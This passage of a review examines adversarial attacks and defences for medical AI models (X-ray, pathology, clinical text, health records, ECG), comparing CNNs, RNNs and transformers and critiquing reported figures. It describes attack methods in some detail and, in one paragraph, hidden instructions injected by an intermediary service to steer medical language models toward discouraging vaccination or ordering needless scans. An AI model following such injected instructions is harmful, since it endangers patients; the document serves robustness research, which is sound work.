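| Tripathi and Mishra | COVID-19 | average drop of 49.3 points |
| Ashraf and colleagues | bacterial, viral or no pneumonia | drop of up to 55 points |
| Pal and colleagues | COVID-19 | accuracy down to 7.41% |

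The comparison contains mistakes. Ashraf and colleagues list Pal's 7.41% as the drop in accuracy, although their literature review gives it as the accuracy that remained after the attack. As a result, the largest drop in the comparison appears as the smallest. They also include a 52.5-point drop that comes from mammograms.

The attacker's knowledge of the model explains part of the spread. The drops of 13 to 24 points reported by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, and of 23 points reported by Kansal, come from black-box tests. With white-box access, gradient attacks reduced the accuracy of Asgari Taghanaki's models to 0%. Either result alone could mislead a reader about how robust those models are.

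Poorly tuned attacks may explain more of it. Gougeh's average drop was 41.1 points under FGSM but only 25.5 under PGD, and Tripathi and Mishra's was 49.3 and 41.5. FGSM should not cause a larger drop than PGD, so either the PGD settings were wrong or the gradients were misleading.

The results of Ashraf and colleagues have a different problem, which is that accuracy under attack barely changes with the attack budget. They tested three CNNs on X-rays of children, with clean accuracies of 82.6% to 86%. Under FGSM, accuracy was between 28% and 38% at every budget from 0.001 to 0.4, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. A weak attack at 0.001 should leave much of the accuracy intact, and a strong white-box attack should push accuracy well below guessing, since it steers each image towards a wrong answer.

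A possible explanation comes from a second table in the article, which lists recall averaged over the three categories in proportion to their size. This is the same quantity as accuracy, and its values for clean images are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.35. The models were therefore guessing on unattacked images as well, at least in the part of the experiment that produced this table. A mismatch between images and labels, or a difference in how the software scaled the pixels, could cause that. The abstract also wrongly reports that PGD reduced accuracy by up to 67%. At that budget, VGG16's accuracy fell from 86% to 33%, a drop of 53 points, and 67% is the share of its answers that were wrong.

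Ashraf and colleagues also generated folders of attacked images. If they saved these images as 8-bit files, rounding would have erased nearly all of a 0.001 change in pixel values, so FGSM could not have caused the 55-point drop they reported for changes of that size.

Preprocessing makes perturbation budgets harder to compare. Many programs rescale pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 1 before passing them to the model. An ε of 8/255 covers eight grey levels on the first scale but only four on the second. If a paper gives ε without saying whether the attack is applied before or after rescaling, readers can't tell which scale ε refers to.

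Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that the medical task also affects the result. They reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. Nine studies tested only binary classification, nine tested a single architecture, and each used only one chest X-ray dataset to draw its conclusions. In their own experiments, with seven models, three datasets and 18 diseases, conclusions about robustness differed greatly depending on the dataset, the architecture and the measure.

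One patient can have several of those diseases at once. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that models that report all of them are easier to attack than models that only separate healthy from diseased, so studies of two-class models overstate the robustness of X-ray models. The evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues (2021), whom they cite, compared tasks with two, three and four labels and found that vulnerability fell slightly as labels were added, though PGD succeeded over 99% of the time on every task.

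Ghamizi and colleagues also question what should count as a successful attack. Radiologists often disagree about an X-ray, so one might accept a diagnosis that another would call an error. Confusing two diseases that have the same treatment also harms the patient less than missing a disease. The researchers therefore propose comparing the model's few most probable diagnoses with the true ones and weighting errors by their risk. Accuracy alone does not distinguish between types of error. Siddiqi and colleagues (2023), for instance, found that PGD reduced a pneumonia model's specificity more than its sensitivity, which means it raised the rate of false alarms more than the rate of missed cases.

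In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models in Medical Imaging*, Senyonga, Mahwire and colleagues (2025) compared a ViT with a CNN at detecting pneumonia in ChestX-ray14 under FGSM, PGD and two other attacks. The abstract states that both models had "high baseline accuracy (>90 percent) even when the models were attacked". This figure is probably accuracy on clean images, because the abstract also describes PGD as among the most disruptive attacks and adversarial training as the best protection. Accuracy above 90% under attack would also conflict with almost everything else known about undefended models.

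Even if accuracy under attack really is 90%, that might mean little. If few of the X-rays show pneumonia, a model can score over 90% by always predicting "no pneumonia", and it would keep that score under attack because no perturbation changes its output. The abstract gives neither ε nor separate figures for the CNN and the ViT, so it offers no basis for preferring one of them.

### Do medical images favour either architecture?

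Medical images may be easier to attack than photographs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026) gives the usual argument that scans of one type look alike and that the diseased area blends into its surroundings. A small perturbation could then be enough to change an image's predicted category. But this would apply to both CNNs and transformers. Image type also matters. Kovalev and Voynov (2019) attacked one CNN design on eight tasks and found tissue slides less vulnerable than chest X-rays.

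The pathology study is still the best evidence of a difference between architectures, and it favours ViTs. It used two cancers, patients from separate hospitals, six attacks and a second CNN as a control. However, it did not match the training recipes. When Bai and colleagues matched them in tests on photographs, most of the ViT's apparent lead shrank or vanished. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* noted in 2025 that there was still no standard comparison of architectures on medical images.

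Kanca Gülsoy, Ayas and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for ViTs in *Evaluating and enhancing the robustness of vision transformers against adversarial attacks*. On public medical datasets, they found that ViTs were vulnerable even to minimal perturbations. They describe strengths and weaknesses relative to leading CNNs, but no clear winner. Adversarial training raised the ViTs' accuracy to over 80%, which suggests that it had a large effect, but the figure can't be compared with results from other studies without the perturbation budget and clean accuracy.

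When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained both kidney models in the pathology study on images attacked with PGD, the ResNet overtook the ViT, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.906 at a budget of 0.0015. On stomach cancer the ViT stayed ahead, with 0.657 against 0.595. The ViT also had fewer changed tiles on kidney cancer under FGSM, at 3.6% against 6.4%, even though its AUROC was lower. At a budget of 0.1, BiT had the fewest changed tiles of the three models, although it had by far the most at 0.0015.

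Even within one study, the better architecture depends on the cancer, the measure and the attack strength. Under the strongest PGD attack, replacing the ordinary ResNet with an ordinary ViT raised the kidney AUROC from 0.429 to 0.827, while changing only the ResNet's training raised it to 0.932.

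## Attacks on models that read clinical text, patient records and heart signals

FGSM makes small changes to numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel. It can't make a small change to a word in a clinical note, because "mild" can only be kept or replaced with another word, such as "severe". It can change only the numbers that represent words inside the model, and the altered numbers may not match any note that a person could write. Diagnosis codes raise the same problem. Laboratory values and heart signals are already numbers, but shifting all of them at once may make no medical sense.

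### A gradient step that lands between words

A language model splits a note into words or word fragments and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. In BERT, a widely used text transformer, each embedding typically has 768 entries. An experimenter with the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries and apply an FGSM step to them.

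Suppose a model represents each word as a vector with two entries and reads a note about "mild" chest pain, whose correct label is "not urgent". The vector for "mild" is (0.2, 0.6), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (0.9, −0.3). With an ε of 0.1, FGSM raises the first entry and lowers the second, giving (0.3, 0.5). This raises the loss by an estimated 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.12, based on the gradient. To turn the new vector back into text, the experimenter looks for the word with the nearest vector.

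| Word | Vector | Distance from (0.3, 0.5) | Estimated rise in loss if it replaces "mild" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.14 | 0 |
| slight | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| moderate | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| severe | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The nearest word is still "mild", so the note doesn't change. The same happens at every ε up to about 0.21, where "moderate" becomes the nearest word. If the experimenter skips this last step and records the model's answer at (0.3, 0.5), the result is for an input that no note can produce.

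Such a result can make a model look more fragile than it is. The vector for "slight" is also within the 0.1 budget, but using that word would raise the loss by only 0.06, half as much as the FGSM step does.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, note that earlier researchers who ran FGSM on the embeddings of recurrent networks had difficulty turning the altered embeddings back into real words. Fahradyan and colleagues still used an embedding attack in their 2026 tests of a small GPT model. A hospital can't tell from their results what someone could achieve by editing a discharge summary. The same doubt applies to Soberano and Condes's figure for clinical notes, because they may also have attacked the embeddings.

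### Using gradients to choose words

The last column of the table shows a better use for the gradient, which is to choose word swaps, so the result is always real text. HotFlip, a method from 2018, subtracts the old word's vector from the new word's, multiplies the difference by the gradient entry by entry, and adds up the products. For "severe" the difference is (0.8, −0.5), which gives 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87. HotFlip ranks possible swaps by this estimate of how much each would increase the model's loss, then searches for a combination that works well together.

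A fair test shouldn't swap in a word that changes the correct answer, as "severe" would in a note about chest pain. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, therefore put four limits on HotFlip's word swaps. The two words had to have similar vectors and be the same part of speech. The attack couldn't replace very common words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself.

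Other attacks need no gradients. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence changes, then replaces the most influential words with close synonyms. TextBugger can find the influential words with or without gradients, then misspells or replaces them. *BBAEG* (2021) combines typing errors, rewritten numbers and synonyms for biomedical terms.

Misspellings are probably the most realistic of these edits, since hospital notes already contain many. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) used gradients to choose where to put them. The models under attack read notes and assigned codes from ICD-9, an older standard list of diagnoses and procedures. The attack changed "hypertension" to "hypertnesion" and "anxiety" to "axiety", which a clinician would easily understand. In one case, codes for diabetes and a urinary tract infection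 replaced two codes for chronic kidney disease in the model's top five.

### Recurrent networks and transformers on the same sentences

Hsieh and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of transformers with recurrent networks on text. They trained an LSTM, a pretrained BERT and a smaller BERT without pretraining to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They then changed one word in each of 100 reviews that all the models had got right. The table gives the attack success rates. The greedy search blanks out each word to find the most important one, then tries replacements from the whole vocabulary until the model's answer changes.

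| How the attack chose the change | LSTM (%) | BERT (%) | Small BERT, no pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| From a list of synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Word with the lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Word with the highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Greedy search | 79 | 52 | 53 |

Pretraining doesn't explain why BERT did better under the greedy search, because the small BERT, which wasn't pretrained, did almost as well. But when the attack replaced the word that received the least attention, it fooled the small BERT twice as often as the LSTM. Hsieh and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that both BERT models consistently did better than the LSTM.

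Attacks also succeeded less often against transformers on two other tasks. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the greedy search succeeded 95% of the time against the LSTM and 75% against BERT. In English-to-German translation, attempts to force a chosen word into the output succeeded 27.5% of the time against an LSTM and 10.5% against a transformer.

Many of the altered reviews may have changed in meaning. Hsieh and colleagues asked people to judge reviews from a version of the greedy search that favours replacements with similar meaning. Its success rates were 78% on the LSTM and 50% on BERT. People gave the original label to only 52.1% of the reviews altered to fool the LSTM, which is close to chance, and to 68.8% of those altered to fool BERT. Counting only the successes that people still read correctly gives roughly corrected rates of about 41%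 for the LSTM (0.78 × 0.521) and 34% for BERT (0.50 × 0.688), which shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 6.

Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the transformer's lead. A simple recurrent network computes each state from the new word and the previous state:

zᵢ = σ(A·xᵢ + B·zᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the vector for word i, A and B are learned matrices, and σ is the activation function. If one word changes, every later state changes too. In a self-attention layer, a change to one word alters only one of the similarity scores that each other word uses. If the word vectors point in random directions and have length 1, the expected size of that alteration is at most

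C·δ/√d

where δ is the largest allowed length of the change to the word's vector, d is the number of entries in the vector, and C measures how far the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. For a d of 768, √d is about 28, so the alteration is small as long as C is small.

However, C may not be small after training. Lovisotto and colleagues measured a stretching factor of about 61 in the first layer of a trained vision transformer. If a text model had the same factor, the bound would be more than twice δ, so it would offer no real protection. The bound also covers only the scores and leaves out the effect of the changed word's value vector on the averages.

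The measurements fit the theory. Changing one word moved the LSTM's internal vectors by an average of 83% of their length, and BERT's by 56%. But the theory depends on only one word changing. FGSM on embeddings shifts every word's vector, so every similarity score can change, and the theory gives no reason to expect a transformer to do better.

BERT's lead on Yelp is also weak evidence of how well it resists attacks that change many words. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text* (Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana, 2025) cites earlier tests on Yelp in which TextFooler often succeeded against BERT-based models.

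### Biomedical and clinical language models

*On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, a 2020 paper, tested BERT on two biomedical tasks. In a much broader 2021 study, Moradi and Samwald attacked four BERT-type models, all pretrained on biomedical or clinical text, on five tasks. Character edits lowered the models' scores by an average of 21.0 points, and word edits by 18.9. The four models were almost equally vulnerable, with average drops of 20.5 to 21.6 points under character edits. These models are small by current standards (BioBERT, for example, has 110 million weights), so the results are mainly of historical interest.

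Only two of the five tasks use clinical language. The other three use abstracts of research papers, and the largest drop, 25.2 points, was on a task that sorts sentences in abstracts into categories such as "method" and "result". On the clinical tasks, character edits lowered scores by 18.9 points for judging whether one medical sentence follows from another and by 19.8 points for rating how similar two sentences are. The scores also measure different things, because the similarity task uses correlation instead of accuracy.

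The attacks were probably not the strongest possible. Moradi and Samwald write that attacks with access to gradients generally did more damage. But averaging their results for TextBugger's character edits gives a drop of 20.3 points with gradients and 21.8 without, which suggests the gradients may have been misleading. For word edits, the drop was larger with gradients, as expected (19.8 points, compared with 18.3 without).

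Some edits also changed the medical meaning. In one example, the attack replaced "acute" with "severe" in a sentence about a heart attack. The words can be synonyms in everyday speech, but in medicine "acute" means that a condition came on suddenly. After the edit, the model no longer concluded that the second sentence followed from the first, which was not clearly a mistake. An evaluation that relies on general synonyms can therefore count a reasonable answer as a successful attack.

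The 2025 test by Maulana and colleagues has the same problem. They trained MedBERT, a medical version of BERT, and several older kinds of model to sort descriptions of lung symptoms into eight categories. Under TextFooler, MedBERT's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 14.6%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 99.98% to 72.3%. A combination of several older models was still 94.6% accurate.

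In one successful attack, TextFooler replaced "mucus" with "pus", among other changes, and the model changed its answer from obstructive lung disease to a category that includes infections. Pus is a sign of infection, so a doctor might also have changed their answer. The same attack turned "feel very tired" into "smell much weary", which no one would write in a real note.

The dataset is also strange, with random rare words in many of its texts, such as "I have a lung that is anticeremonial healthy". All three models had scored above 99.9% before the attack. Maulana and colleagues call this accuracy unrealistic and suspect overfitting or leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. The abstract gives the success rate against MedBERT as 76.8%, but the results table gives 85.4%, which matches the fall in accuracy. When the researchers used a BERT model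 to choose the replacement words, MedBERT's accuracy was 64.7%. MedBERT may well be more fragile than a random forest on these texts, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the attack picks synonyms. The study did not include a recurrent network.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, found large differences between transformers on general text. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, but neither it nor a second attack ever succeeded against Flan-T5 or RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Gidatkar and colleagues attribute this to effective defensive mechanisms. A 0% success rate is also a reason to check the set-up, because any attack would fail against a classifier that gives every text the same answer. BERT's accuracy of 48% before the attack is another reason for caution.

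Attacks on newer language models often change the instructions around a patient's note rather than the note itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes tests of two types of attack on three GPT models with 1,200 patient notes. In one, the attacker controls a service between the user and the model and adds hidden instructions to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often or order unnecessary scans. In the other, the attacker changes the model itself through further training. Neither resembles FGSM, so a hospital can't judge a model's resistance to these attacks from its robustness to small changes in embeddings.

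### Laboratory values and diagnosis codes

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained an LSTM to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. They used MIMIC-III, a public database from a hospital in Boston. Each patient's record had 19 laboratory values and vital signs for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers in all. The researchers rescaled every variable so that its lowest value in the data became 0 and its highest 1.

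On that scale, ε is a share of each variable's range. If sodium runs from 125 to 155 millimoles per litre, an ε of 0.05 allows a change of 1.5 millimoles per litre. If heart rate runs from 40 to 140 beats per minute, the same ε allows a change of 5 beats per minute. Both changes are small enough to pass for measurement error.

But FGSM would change nearly all 912 numbers at once. It could raise sodium at one hour and lower it at the next, even if both entries came from the same blood sample. The 19 variables also include acidity (pH), carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, and a doctor can calculate any one of these from the other two. FGSM could change them so that they no longer agree. Because Sun and colleagues filled gaps with each patient's average, FGSM would also alter some values that were never measured.

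Sun and colleagues therefore looked for attacks that change few values. Their method adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the changes, and at each step it resets very small changes to zero. Among patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, the method could reverse the prediction for more than half by changing 3% of the values, or about 27 of the 912. No value moved by more than 15% of its range. For sodium in the example above, that limit is 4.5 millimoles per litre, enough to turn a normal result into an abnormal one. Making the model miss a patient who would die was harder than causing a false alarm.

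The attack mostly changed values from recent hours. Sun and colleagues attribute this to an LSTM gradually forgetting earlier values. They didn't test a transformer. A transformer can give an early hour as much weight as a late one, so it might be vulnerable elsewhere in the record.

Diagnosis codes are discrete, like words. If a model stores each code as 1 when the patient has the diagnosis and 0 otherwise, FGSM with an ε of 0.1 can change the value for heart failure from 1 to 0.9 and the values for many absent diagnoses from 0 to 0.1. Rounding restores the original record. With an ε of 1, the attack could add every absent code whose gradient is positive. In a dataset with 8,692 codes, it could add more than 4,000 diagnoses to one patient's record.

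A realistic attack swaps a few codes instead. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) did this with insurance claims from patients who had about 40 visits each. The attack has no access to the model beyond the risk score. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose a visit and a code within it, then tries up to ten replacements from the same disease category. It could change at most five codes, or roughly 3% of a typical record. *SurvAttack* (2024) similarly uses a medical ontology, a structured map of related terms, to guide its changes to records.

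Ye and colleagues tested three models on the same data: Retain, a recurrent network; SAnD, a transformer; and HiTANet, an attention network that also uses the timing of visits. They report success rates, but they divide the number of successful attacks by the size of the whole test set, so the figures are actually accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Condition to predict | Retain (RNN) | SAnD (transformer) | HiTANet (attention and timing) |
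|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 8.98 | 3.46 | 23.05 |
| Kidney disease | 8.84 | 12.93 | 21.89 |
| Dementia | 14.68 | 4.40 | 26.83 |

Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because SAnD lost less accuracy than Retain on heart failure and dementia. They suggest that errors build up in a recurrent network as it reads one visit after another. They leave kidney disease, where SAnD lost more accuracy than Retain, out of their recommendation, and HiTANet's results show that attention alone doesn't protect a model. A model that rarely predicts disease could also have a small drop in accuracy, because its answers would be hard to change and three quarters of the patients in each dataset did not have the condition.

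In one case, three swaps lowered HiTANet's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33 and reversed its prediction. One swap replaced low back pain with a neck condition, which should hardly affect a heart failure prediction.

Using gradients did not always make attacks on codes more damaging. Ye and colleagues compared their black-box attack on Retain with LAVA, the white-box method from *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019). LAVA did more damage on heart failure (12.34 points) and kidney disease (10.85 points), but less on dementia (11.39 points, against 14.68 for the black-box attack). Ye and colleagues suspect that the smaller dementia dataset made the gradients inaccurate.

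Censinet, the risk-management company that repeats Soberano and Condes's figures, also publishes a more dramatic result for a transformer. According to one of its web pages, FGSM and JSMA lowered the accuracy of a graph convolutional transformer from 86% to about 57%, and its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.51, on data from MIMIC-III and eICU, another intensive care database. *Learning the Graphical Structure of Electronic Health Records with Graph Convolutional Transformer* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of model, which is meant to learn how diagnoses and treatments relate to each other when the record leaves those links out.

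The text of Censinet's page doesn't name the study behind the figures or its authors, and no primary paper with these numbers has turned up. The page gives one set of figures for two very different attacks, FGSM and JSMA, without stating ε or whether the attacks changed codes or embeddings. It uses the result to support a passage about black-box attacks, although both attacks need gradients.

The AUC of 0.51 is odd too. A strong gradient attack should push it well below 0.5, as PGD did on the stomach cancer slides. A value near 0.5 suggests that the attack erased the information in the records. Until someone finds the original study, a hospital shouldn't rely on these numbers.

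No published experiment appears to have trained a recurrent network and a transformer on the same clinical data and attacked both with FGSM at the same perturbation size. Ye and colleagues come closest, but they attacked by swapping codes. Hsieh and colleagues and *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models* (2020) made the comparison on text, but used general language tasks.

### Heart signals

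An ECG is a series of voltages, so FGSM applies to it directly, but the result often looks wrong to a cardiologist. The sign function moves every sample up or down by the full ε. Neighbouring samples often have gradients with the same sign, so the attack raises one stretch of the trace by ε and lowers the next by ε. With an ε of 0.02 millivolts, the trace jumps by an extra 0.04 millivolts where the two stretches meet. Both FGSM and PGD leave these square steps, which the heart doesn't produce and which stand out on the flat parts between heartbeats.

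*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) introduced a smoother attack. It targeted a CNN that sorted recordings from a single pair of electrodes, like those from a smartwatch, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and other rhythms. The CNN's accuracy was 88% before the attack. The published version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Nature Medicine, 2020), reports that human experts could not see the smoothed changes and that the model was still vulnerable to them.

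Smoothing replaces the change at each sample with a weighted average of the changes around it. If the average covers three samples with equal weights, the sudden drop of 0.04 millivolts becomes three smaller drops of about 0.013. The researchers used bell-shaped weights, which are largest for the nearest samples.

Smoothing a finished FGSM perturbation could stop it from fooling the model, because changes that alternate up and down would mostly cancel. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) explains that the researchers instead built the smoothing into the attack's objective, so that the search finds patterns that still work after smoothing. They could also combine and alter known adversarial examples to make new ones, which suggests that the model's failures were not rare isolated points.

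If a cardiologist reviews every recording, the square steps in the trace might reveal a plain FGSM attack, so the smoothed version is the better test. A watch that analyses heart rhythm without human review has no such check, so the plain attack could be enough.

The Nature Medicine study covers only a CNN, and Soberano and Condes attacked only an RNN on their ECG dataset. No study seems to have tested a recurrent network and a transformer on the same ECG dataset. A fair test would need the same ε in millivolts and the same smoothing for both models, since a transformer that splits the signal into short segments may react differently to slow changes than a network that reads it sample by sample.

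## Adversarial training, certified guarantees and what they cost

Without a defence, nearly every model in the experiments on photographs and medical images lost most of its accuracy once the attack was strong enough. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked examples. It can help a lot, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary scans and may protect only against the attack used in training. Certified methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, but they cover only small changes.

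### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the total loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has raised it as far as the budget allows:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its true answer, and δ is the perturbation. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss large, and the developer chooses θ to keep the loss small even for the worst δ.

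No one can find the exact maximum for a large deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes one training step. The program runs N steps of PGD on a training image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked image, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. It then repeats the process on the next image, using the updated model.

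The effect of such a step on the weights can be worked out for the earlier linear model, which had 1,000 inputs and weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and gave a patient a score of +0.8. The patient's inputs averaged 0.016 in the direction of the right answer, since 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.8. FGSM with an ε of 0.02 moves every input 0.02 the other way, so the average becomes 0.004 in the direction of the wrong answer. An ordinary training step would therefore increase the average size of the weights, but an adversarial step reduces it. A weight grows only if its input was originally more than 0.02 in the direction of the right answer.

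Adversarial training teaches a model to rely on evidence that an attacker can't reverse within the perturbation budget. The model also stops using weaker evidence that would have helped on unperturbed images, which is one reason its accuracy on those images tends to fall.

Adversarial training also requires more computation. PGD with seven steps needs seven gradient computations for the attack and an eighth for the weights, so training takes about eight times as long as usual. FGSM needs only one for the attack, which doubles the computation. This speed advantage over PGD makes FGSM examples attractive for training.

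### Models that learn to beat only FGSM

Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. After training on plain FGSM examples, the model classified 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. When they started FGSM from a random point instead, accuracy under PGD was 44.01%. A slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%. Training on seven-step PGD examples gave 50.69% and took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 for FGSM.

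Wong and colleagues called the collapse catastrophic overfitting. It tends to happen suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which accuracy under PGD dropped at around the 13th pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the fixed length of the FGSM step. If every attack in training lands ε away from the image, the model only has to be right at that distance, and the loss can still rise steeply closer to the image. They show a collapsed model that often gave wrong answers under FGSM with an ε of 2/255 but did well at 6/255. PGD takes shorter steps, so it finds the errors at these smaller distances.

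Transformers can also have this problem, although early evidence suggested that they avoid it. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that plain FGSM training worked on ViTs without catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where a small ViT trained on FGSM examples kept 25.4% accuracy under both FGSM and ten-step PGD. But the same kind of ViT collapsed on PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images. The table gives its accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

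| Training of the ViT | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| FGSM examples | 57.0 | 82.4 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| SORA (one step of varying length) | 76.7 | 52.0 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| Two-step PGD examples | 74.3 | 49.9 | 46.9 | 43.1 |

The FGSM-trained ViT was 25 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.0%, but a developer who retested it with FGSM alone would see robust accuracy rise from 17.9% to 82.4% and might consider the problem solved. Adding one step to the training attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 43.1%.

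Teymourian and colleagues suggest that ViTs are less prone to catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but their PathMNIST results don't. They think fine textures and similar-looking categories make the medical images harder, and their CNNs collapsed on PathMNIST too. The ViT figures, unlike most of the CNN figures, have no measure of spread, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

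Two other training methods left the ViT with 18.64% accuracy on clean images and under every attack, probably because the model gave every image the same answer.

Developers can watch for a collapse with almost no extra computation. Training already computes one gradient before the attack step and another after it, and Teymourian and colleagues measure how closely the two point in the same direction. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

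Training against stronger attacks usually lowers clean accuracy more. On PathMNIST, an ordinary CNN scored 88.2% on clean images and 0.5% under AutoAttack. With two-step PGD training it scored 83.5% and 40.8%, and with ten-step training 77.6% and 50.7%. The small ViT lost far more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where two-step training lowered it from 73.0% to 45.7%, and the model scored only 22.2% under AutoAttack. ViTs are poorly suited to such small datasets. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues' transformer lost only about 10 points of clean accuracy.

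### Defences tested on medical images

In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT and two CNNs to distinguish five skin conditions, including eczema and melanoma. PGD lowered the ViT's accuracy from 94.4% to 27.6%, and adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images to 90.0%. The same training raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 70.0% to 81.6% and that of VGG16, an older CNN, from 54.4% to 82.6%.

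They used only PGD attacks for both training and testing. They don't state the budget, so their 90.0% is as hard to compare with other results as Kanca Gülsoy and colleagues' figure of over 80%. They also don't report training time or clean accuracy after adversarial training, so its effect on both is unknown.

It would be remarkable for a ViT to keep 90.0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack newly generated against it. Sadik and colleagues may instead have retested it on images that had fooled the old model, since they write that the training "generalizes well across previously misclassified perturbations". That would be a transfer attack, which is usually much weaker. A similar doubt applies to their conclusion that ViTs are more vulnerable than CNNs. They also set out to test whether perturbations made for the ViT fool CNNs. If the 70.0% and 54.4% figures come from that test, the CNNs faced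 an easier attack than the ViT did.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* describes a harder test, on 3,297 images of benign and malignant skin lesions. The five models, all CNNs, trained on ten-step PGD examples with a budget of 2/255. They were then tested at a budget of 4/255 and against two of AutoAttack's four attacks, a self-adjusting PGD and Square Attack.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training (%) | Clean, adversarial training (%) | FGSM, adversarial training (%) | Two AutoAttack attacks, ordinary training (%) | Two AutoAttack attacks, adversarial training (%) |
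|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 12.7 | 73.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

ConvNeXt gained 61 points of accuracy under attack and lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, a trade some hospitals might accept. The other networks lost between 15 and 41.5 points of clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B2 ended less accurate than a program that calls every lesion benign, which would be right about 55% of the time.

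Three of the trained networks did better under FGSM than on clean images, the same warning sign as in the collapsed ViT. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 even had an AUROC below 0.5 on clean images (0.45 and 0.39). This is possibly because an attack computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. A model can learn to use this information, which clean images lack.

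The training seems to have gone wrong for these networks, whatever the cause. The article attributes ConvNeXt's 27-point lead over DenseNet121 to its architecture, but the lead could equally reflect a training recipe that worked for ConvNeXt and failed for the others. Ten-step PGD training needs about 11 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training, so the researchers trained each network only once.

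Almalik and colleagues tried a defence that needs less computation, SEViT, on the ViTs they had trained to detect tuberculosis and diabetic retinopathy. Attacks disturb a ViT's early layers less than its late ones, so SEViT adds a small classifier after each of the first five layers and takes a majority vote among the predictions of these five classifiers and the ViT. The ViT itself needs no further training.

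Under the self-adjusting PGD, with a budget of about eight grey levels, the undefended tuberculosis model was 21.3% accurate and Almalik and colleagues' defended version was 86.5% accurate. On retinal photographs, the figures were 0.0% and 79.0%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points for the X-rays and 12.0 points for the retinal photographs.

However, the attacks targeted only the original ViT, as if the attacker didn't know about the five added classifiers. Almalik and colleagues left testing against a fully informed attacker for future work.

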